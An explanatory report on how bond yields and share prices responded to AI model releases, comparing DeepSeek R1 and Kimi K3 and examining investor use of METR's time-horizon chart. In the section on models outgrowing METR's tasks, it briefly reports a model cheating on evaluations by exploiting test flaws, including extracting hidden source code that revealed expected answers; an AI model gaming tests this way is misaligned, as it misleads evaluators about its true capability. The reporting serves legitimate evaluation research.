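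Combining open and closed models could also hide the effect of forecasts. When Björkegren looked at closed models alone, yields fell more where forecasts moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect. Among open models, yields rose very slightly more where forecasts moved earlier. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, so the studies may not conflict. Björkegren also found no consistent difference between stronger and weaker models, between models near the frontier and those further behind, or between Chinese and other open models.

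The two studies disagree on some closed releases. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March. Those dates are 33 trading days apart, so the shorter windows around them don't overlap. Andrews and Farboodi count the preview of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and Björkegren counts the full version that December. With so few events, choices like these could change the estimates noticeably.

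The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. When Björkegren compared the median change with changes around random dates, most of the rise was within the normal range. Open and closed releases also often came close together. Anthropic released Claude 2 a week before Meta released Llama 2, so their 31-day windows share 26 days, and separating their effects on those days depends entirely on the statistical model. Still, the gap between open and closed releases was larger than randomly relabelling the same dates would usually produce.

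If the gap is real, bond investors were reacting to more than how capable the models were. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more kinds of company to invest in AI, which would increase borrowing, or that investors expect the gains to go to different people. The two kinds of release may also have happened to fall at different moments in the bond market.

### Why yields might fall on good news

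The simplest reading of the formula is that releases made investors expect slower growth in consumption. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. That would remove most of a normal growth rate of about 2%, and it is hard to see why news of faster AI progress would lower expectations that much.

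Alternatively, investors may have come to think that extinction or extreme abundance was less likely. The annual probability would have to fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. It can't fall below zero, so investors would have to have started with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% over a decade. That seems high for the bond market as a whole.

Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation by comparing the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS. Both would become worthless if money did, so a change in the odds of that outcome should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But for bonds maturing in nine years or more, ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS, so changing odds of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the change in yields. Investors may also have expected lower inflation. Greater uncertainty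 about growth would lower yields too, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it contributed very little.

The total is hard to explain under any interpretation, because yields did not fall by anywhere near three percentage points. The estimates compare yields with what they would have been without the releases, so if the total is right, something else must have raised yields by a similar amount. Any error shared by the 30 estimates also accumulates in the total.

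Other explanations allow growth to rise while yields fall. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI makes shareholders richer, while many other people, including those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds, fear for their wages and save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in the model falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Ricardo Caballero, another economist whom Andrews and Farboodi discuss, offers an explanation in which nobody has to become poorer. Wealthy people save a larger share of what they have, so if AI makes them wealthier, demand for safe assets rises.

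Treasuries may also become safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig start from Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth should therefore improve its finances a good deal. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points.

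On that estimate, an extra 0.013 percentage points of annual growth would be enough to explain the nine-basis-point fall that Kung and Paron cite from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, a much smaller change in beliefs than the other interpretations require. The estimate is rough, though. Elsewhere in their essay, Kung and Paron give 101 basis points for the same scenario, and they warn that Congress could return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

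If investors thought the government had become less likely to default, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price around releases. That counts against the simplest form of the argument, but the insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, which is another way a government in financial trouble can reduce its debts.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds. A lower premium could reflect either safer government debt or stronger demand for safe savings. PIMCO manages bonds, so at least one large investor now uses this research to think about interest rates. If enough others do, they may buy bonds before the next release, and the fall in yields could become smaller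 or start earlier.

None of this explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts later. Andrews and Farboodi point to another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones, so the slower group may also have been good news, but to a lesser degree. Nearly all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was soon above 95% and had little room left to rise.

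Over longer periods, AI can also raise yields by making companies borrow more. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) think new technology bonds are already raising yields. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), MSCI reports that long-term Treasury yields reached multiyear highs by September 2026 but doubts that AI debt explains much of the rise. The gap between many hyperscalers' borrowing costs and the government's has widened since 2025, so the hyperscalers' bonds are becoming less close substitutes for Treasuries. Yields can fall ten basis points around a release and still rise a lot over the year.

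### Which companies' shares moved

Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the 30 model releases they studied. Investors may have expected the releases, or good news for one company may have been bad news for another.

Comparing companies can reveal an effect that doesn't show up in an index. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) asked which companies' workers could most easily use AI. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether ChatGPT or tools built on similar models could halve the time needed for each of 19,265 job tasks. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, then used public employee profiles to estimate a score for each listed company.

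In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the fifth of companies with the highest scores returned over 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the lowest-scoring fifth. The gap was about as large between companies in the same industry, so it wasn't simply due to a rise in technology shares. A revised version of *Generative AI and Firm Values* puts the total gap at 5% over the two weeks. The pattern didn't hold in every industry, and among property companies, those with higher scores did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them.

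At a conference, Schubert said that the same group of companies gained again when GPT-4 came out, according to the transcript in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026). Companies with large collections of data, or staff who knew how to use it, gained more. This makes sense if investors were working out who could profit from the models. But two releases are a very small sample, and any other news in those weeks that favoured companies with many office workers would have produced the same pattern.

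*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers more releases, 29 from frontier labs and 36 from others. Before each one, it ranks American companies by how sensitive their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. The most sensitive shares outperformed the least sensitive in the few days around major releases. Because the ranking uses earlier share prices, the result can't show whether traders were judging the new model or just buying the shares that usually rise on AI news.

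These studies are better evidence that model releases change investors' views of who will benefit from AI than that they change total investment. Most of the companies studied use AI rather than build it, and a higher share price gives an insurer or a publisher no particular reason to invest in data centres.

### Working backwards from spending

Wachter and Wachter derived their estimate of a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity from the five largest builders' spending. They assume that before the boom these companies were only replacing equipment as it wore out. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022, and if a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, they must have owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, a jump in productivity by some factor makes them want that many times as much capital. They buy the extra capital in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in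 each of the next three. Total spending over the four years is then

spending = K₀ × (δ + F − 1 + 3δF)

where K₀ is the original $620 billion, δ is the 25% rate of wear, and F is the productivity factor. Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an F of 2.69.

Nearly half of that spending is the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. If 2027 only matched the $755 billion expected for 2026, the factor would be about 2.4. The jump is also supposed to have happened before 2024, but some of the spending may be a bet on future progress, in which case the jump so far was smaller.

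Wachter and Wachter mainly assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even, so the companies are right on average about what AI will earn. They also assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of 2029 and 2030. With these assumptions, they get between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030. Safe interest rates rise by about half a percentage point in their model, whereas Treasury yields fell around releases. These results are compatible because the model describes a lasting change in the economy and the bond studies measure a few weeks, but the bond evidence gives the model no support.

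Rivalry would make the method overestimate productivity. If each of five companies builds enough to win most of the market, together they will build far more than the market needs, even if each has a realistic view of the technology. A factor of 2 would justify about $1,705 billion of spending under the formula. If the other $747 billion came from companies trying to stay ahead of one another, the method would still give a factor of 2.7.

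Wachter and Wachter recognise this problem and also calculate a factor for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so they conclude that the implied jump is large even under this assumption. But five companies can't all be the only survivor. Oracle's factor also probably reflects a small builder entering a new business more than it reflects the technology, since its spending started from only $5 billion. The estimates could also understate the jump if cautious managers build too little or companies hold back capacity to keep prices high.

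An outside investor who took the factor of 2.7 as a reason to finance another data centre would simply be copying the existing builders.

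## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two Chinese releases compared

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 are open-weight Chinese models that both scored close to the best American models of their day but differed greatly in price. Comparing them can help show what investors found important about each release, which averages over dozens of releases don't show. DeepSeek, a lab controlled by a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba, launched K3 in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two. American technology shares fell by about 3% each time, but the heaviest losses were at chip and data-centre companies after R1 and at rival Chinese labs after K3.

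### Similar scores, different prices

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Other companies could download R1 and sell access to it, so its price could not stay far above the cost of renting the chips to run it.

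K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, roughly half OpenAI's price, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete the tests. The total cost of running them is therefore a better comparison. It was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares.

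A 29% saving matters to a customer with a large bill, but it gave investors little reason to think frontier AI would need far fewer chips.

### Which shares fell

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

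Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value on 27 January, a record for any company on Wall Street, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). Some of its customers' other suppliers fell by a larger percentage, including Vertiv, which builds data-centre equipment (29.9%), and the power company Vistra (28.3%). Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly. These moves are consistent with investors expecting AI to need less hardware and seeing that as good news for the companies that buy the hardware.

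Companies that use AI also seem to have gained. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compares American companies that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 with those that had not. From 21 to 28 January, the first group's shares returned about 1.2% more than the second's after adjusting for market movements, a gain worth roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, lost an average of 4.6%. Zhao found no gap between users and non-users in the six trading days before the release, and the gain did not reverse over the following month.

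Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much computing frontier AI requires, and K3 as news that one more company could supply frontier AI. Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed to a new supplier. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, and neither company had a large cloud, advertising or shopping business to fall back on. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but they have many other sources of revenue, and their shares barely moved. The Chinese commentary *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, published by TMTPost, similarly argues that investors now thought a model company's lead might not last as long as they had assumed.

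K3 cost 3.4 times as much to test as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and was much slower, so undercutting on price alone can't explain Zhipu's fall. Investors may have been paying for Zhipu's position as the best open-weight lab. Its very high valuation also left more room for a fall, whatever the news. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) put its market value after the fall at HK$515 billion, about $66 billion. Moonshot was then reportedly seeking to list at about $30 billion.

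### Why the comparison doesn't prove cause

Taboga measures each change from the closing price on the first date to that on the last. Since 24 January 2025 was a Friday, the R1 column covers one trading day, while the K3 column covers two. Taboga acknowledges that the exact dates are somewhat arbitrary, and they make a large difference for Zhipu. Its shares fell 28.5% on 17 July, by TechWeb's figures, so they must already have fallen about 9% on 16 July. Chinese reports date K3's launch to 17 July, so some of the loss may have come from leaks or unrelated news. The shares fell another 19.6% on the next trading day, after Taboga's window closed. Including that day would bring the loss to about 48%.

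Companies were reporting their quarterly results during both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revising their view of chip companies generally, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not adjust the returns for any of this and claims no causal effect. The other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures aren't even an upper limit on the releases' effect.

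The table also can't show whether rival Chinese labs would have suffered as badly from R1, because Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025. Nvidia's shares may also have fallen less in 2026 because its sales had grown rapidly for eighteen months after R1, which gave investors reason to be calmer about a second Chinese model, even one that was just as cheap.

Chinese chip shares are a further complication. In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, Li studies 152 companies listed in mainland China. Over the 20 trading days after R1's release, 38 suppliers of computing power outperformed the market by an average of 29%, while 99 companies that apply AI slightly underperformed. Investors in China may have expected DeepSeek's success to create demand for domestic computing. But the results depend on which index represents the market. Together, the 152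 companies gained 3.6% relative to an index of 300 large companies but lost 4.2% relative to a broader index of 1,000, and Li does not repeat the comparison between suppliers and users with the broader index.

Shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% after K3's release. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributes the rise to expectations that competition between AI developers would increase infrastructure spending. A strong, relatively cheap model can evidently raise or lower a chip company's share price, depending on whose chips investors expect it to run on.

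### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure that frightened investors had been public for a month. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, gives the figure for V3, the general model on which DeepSeek then built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The technical report states that the figure covers only the official training and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments", in which researchers change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The figure estimates what it would cost to rent the chips, so it also leaves out salaries and the full cost of buying a cluster. It doesn't include R1's own training either, although a later account put the cost of the main extra stage at only about $294,000.

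Experiments can use a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an American open model, describes testing four settings for one stage of training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that single number took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's final post-training. The two projects used different methods, so the ratio is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own experiments, but it shows that the cost of a final run can be a misleading guide to the budget for developing a model.

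The figure is plausible as an estimate of the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. Taboga notes that other analysts have questioned DeepSeek's wider claims about its costs.

Much of what shocked investors about V3's low cost was ordinary progress that they had not been following. Stanford University estimated that training compute cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which made V3 look very cheap, but GPT-4 was 21 months older than V3. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues later estimated, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen about 23-fold in that time, to $3.4 million. DeepSeek had still done well, because V3 was a better model than GPT-4.

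### A week's delay

News reports soon left out details of the claim. Carew and colleagues correctly connect the "less than $6 million" with V3 but don't mention what it excludes. Others applied the low cost to R1, such as Li, who gives R1's training cost as 3 to 5% of OpenAI's. The original number was sound, unlike the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but both lost their qualifications in much the same way as they were repeated.

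President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. The timing made it easy to mistakenly compare DeepSeek's training cost with Stargate's budget, even though a single training run uses only a small part of the capacity such a budget would build.

American AI shares rose sharply on 22 January, after the Stargate announcement, although R1 had been available for two days. They crashed on Monday 27 January. By the weekend before the crash, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

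Part of the delay was reasonable. Outsiders needed time to run R1 and check that it was as good as DeepSeek said, and Taboga thinks prices moved once these analyses and the first adoption figures had circulated. The app's popularity was not evidence of what training had cost, but it drew wide attention to the story, which matters to short-term traders who bet on what others will believe.

It is hard to test whether attention caused the fall. Zhao reports that American internet searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January, the day after the crash, and the crash itself gave people a reason to search. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts, dates the peak in public attention to 27 January, but its researchers chose that date partly because of the market reaction.

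Investors reacted much faster to K3. They began comparing it with DeepSeek almost immediately, and Taboga finds no similar delay. They already had a story about cheap Chinese models, although K3 fitted it poorly.

### What happened to investment

Within two weeks of the crash, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans to spend a combined total of more than $320 billion in 2025, up from $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, 42% more than in 2024, and Amazon over $100 billion.

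Shareholders were less enthusiastic. Alphabet and Microsoft each lost about $200 billion of market value after reporting disappointing cloud growth and large spending increases. Meta also increased its spending, but its shares rose, apparently because investors could see AI improving its advertising business. Investors seem to have cared more about visible revenue than about R1.

These announcements are weak evidence that the companies had considered R1 and rejected the argument for building less. Microsoft's chief executive had already committed to $80 billion before the crash, and two weeks is too short to redesign a building programme. Better evidence came over the rest of the year, when Amazon and Alphabet both spent well over their February plans. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, a year after R1, Amazon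 planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet about $185 billion.

Venture funding also continued. SoftBank was still discussing its investment in OpenAI in early February 2025, and the $40 billion round went ahead in March.

Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, which began shortly after K3's release, it reported $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter. Customers order chips well in advance, so the latest figure can't yet show much about K3's effect, but the fall in demand that investors feared in January 2025 did not happen.

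Selling may still have been reasonable. A 17% fall is what one would expect if investors suddenly saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's value would halve, and that risk could have been real even though it didn't come about.

The growth in use was even faster. Taboga gives estimates for OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers can reach many companies' models.

| Week beginning | Total use, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
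|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American labs lost most of their share but still handled nearly 40 times as many tokens as before. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its users can switch models unusually easily, so the labs have probably kept more of their customers elsewhere. Tokens are also a rough measure of computing, because small models need much less computing per token than large ones.

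### When cheaper AI needs more chips

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued after R1's release that cheaper techniques would increase demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If AI becomes cheap enough, people will use it for jobs that were not worth the cost before. Whether total computing rises depends on how many such jobs there are.

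If a task needs one tenth as much computing as before and its price also falls to a tenth, total computing rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks. Economists measure how demand responds to price by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If ε stays constant, this price cut multiplies use by 10^ε.

| Elasticity ε | Growth in use | Change in total computing |
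|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3-fold | −37% |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | none |
| 1.2 | 16-fold | +58% |

The dividing line for the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1 only if the price falls by the same factor as the computing per task. If the price falls by a factor f and the computing per task by a factor s, total computing changes by a factor of f^ε/s. R1's price was about 27 times below that of o1-preview, but some of the difference may have been OpenAI's profit margin. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, note that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of R1's release, faster than its costs are likely to have fallen. If R1 really needed a third as much computing per task, a 27-fold price cut would raise total computing as long as ε was above one third.

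The argument is less likely to hold if labs keep part of the savings. If the computing needed per task falls tenfold but the price falls only to a third, ε has to be above about 2.1 for total demand for computing to rise. Nvidia's shareholders therefore had good reason to welcome a price war between labs, even though the labs' own investors would not.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run price elasticities of demand just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox. Even these estimates may be too high, because they come from comparing companies that sell access to the same open model. When one company cuts its price, some of its extra customers come from the others, which adds nothing to total use. But businesses need time to find new uses for AI, so the long-run response could be much larger.

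The figures don't establish Taboga's claim that the growth since R1 is the Jevons paradox in practice. Models also became far more capable in those eighteen months, and customers would have used better models more even at the same price. During 2025 the average price OpenRouter's users paid per token changed little, because many moved to better models as the older ones became cheap. Agents also added to demand, since they work through long tasks and use many more tokens than a chatbot.

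Demand for K3 did not depend on a dramatic price cut. Within days of its release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power (Caixin, *Kimi新发模型K3暂停新用户订阅 其他大模型公司股价下挫*, 2026). Analysts quoted by the *South China Morning Post* expected demand for compute to keep rising, although K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy (Liu, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, 2026).

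Cheaper AI could still reduce demand for chips if customers ran out of valuable tasks, or if checking the answers was the slow part of their work. When training gets cheaper, a lab that wants to beat its rivals will probably spend the savings on a better model, but one that is satisfied with its current performance can buy less computing.

Even strong growth in use could come too late for some investors. If the computing needed per task fell tenfold overnight and use then grew 2.5-fold a year, total computing would take about two and a half years to return to its starting level. That is roughly half the time lenders expect an AI chip to hold its value, and a data-centre owner with loan payments might not survive that long.

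## The METR time-horizon chart and the case for publishing it

Investors judged R1 and K3 individually. A chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, instead shows leading models since 2019 on a single rising trend that anyone can extend into the future. METR designed the measurement to help people judge the risks of AI, but investors now also use it to gauge how fast AI is improving.

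METR's staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to give the public and policymakers independent evaluations of leading models, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of an April 2026 *New York Times* profile. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. METR worries especially about AI systems that could take over AI research and then build ever better successors, so it mainly tests software work. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says METR also chose software because AI developers concentrate on it and a computer can easily check the answers.

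### How the measurement works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need.

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of several files is likely to contain a password, take seconds. Writing a simple script to process a table of data takes minutes. One of the longest tasks, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it, takes about eight hours.

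METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂h − log₂t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

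The table uses estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate comes from Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a Bloomberg podcast interview with two METR staff members.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
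| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. By April, Odd Lots gave the doubling time as about four months.

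If a 12-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours after a year, or nearly two and a half working weeks. In the same time, it would reach only 39 hours at the original seven-month pace and about 206 at the 89-day pace. News reports didn't always use the latest figure. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* still gave the doubling time as seven months and described it as the time AI takes to get "twice as good", which is not what the chart measures.

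### When the models outgrew the tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

In June, METR (2026) also found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

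On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, models had improved over the previous year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

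### What investors do with the chart

The *New York Times* profile describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and says the claim that the chart is "holding up the global stock market" may be only a slight exaggeration. Odd Lots reports that investors widely use the chart to argue that AI companies will do well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that businesspeople, as well as researchers and engineers, have shared it endlessly on X.

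These reports are good evidence that investors know the chart, but none of them links a new time-horizon estimate to a share price or a funding decision. A fund's letter to its clients or an analyst's valuation that used a time horizon to forecast sales would be stronger evidence, because it would show which step of the argument depended on METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. *How to game the METR plot* suggests, from anecdotes, that the chart has influenced large investments, but acknowledges that this isn't first-hand knowledge from being "in any boardrooms".

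The event studies of bonds and shares can't isolate the effect of METR's chart, because they use the dates of model releases. METR often publishes its estimates later. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR added it to the chart on 19 December. A researcher could therefore test whether AI shares moved when METR published an unexpectedly long horizon, after the first reaction to the model itself. But there are few such dates, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

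In at least one large private funding round, a METR time-horizon estimate came too late to set the price. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its $30 billion round. The earlier chart may still have made investors more optimistic about AI.

### From a time horizon to a revenue forecast

An investor can't tell from a model's time horizon what customers will pay. Suppose a software engineer costs $100 an hour and a task takes 12 hours, so doing it by hand costs $1,200. An AI attempt costs $50 and succeeds half the time, so it saves $600 of labor on average, before subtracting the cost of the attempt and of checking the result. If checking takes one hour, the customer gains $450 on average by trying the AI first. If checking takes six hours, the customer loses $50 on average and has no reason to buy, even though the model's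 time horizon is the same.

The required success rate changes this calculation a great deal. Odd Lots reports that the horizon at 80% success is about two doublings shorter than at 50%, so a 12-hour horizon becomes about three hours. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives about seven minutes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler model, in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute of a task's length. For the same 12-hour horizon, that model would give nearly four hours at 80% and ten minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The chart therefore gives little direct support to a forecast of sales to customers who need near-perfect work.

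METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Customers who can tell which tasks it always completes could get a lot of value from the model, even if its average success rate makes it look unreliable.

The choice of tasks matters even more for a forecast that covers the whole economy. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks also have unusually complete instructions and clear criteria for success. An eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer roughly eight hours, while an experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

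In a METR trial that the *New York Times* profile describes, developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20%, much smaller than the growth in the time horizon alone would suggest. A company's customers may notice the smaller improvement and pay accordingly.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates the frontier's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026 by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style horizons. The companies' figures for real work were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gap, but it is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. These ratios are uncertain because they depend on Naam's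 conversion and because some of the tasks employees gave the models may have been impossible. Even so, they give investors good reason not to treat the METR trend as a forecast of how much office work companies can automate.

**The small number of long tasks** makes the horizon estimates for individual models imprecise. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated how long people would take on the other 26. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the earlier set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

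The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, a range of just over two doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than eight months of progress. An investor who expects sales to take off once models can do a full day's work could misjudge the timing by months, even with a perfect forecast of the trend. The self-driving companies found that a delay can be very expensive even when the technology eventually works. In a January 2026 article for METR (2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

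The doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But this check doesn't cover the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

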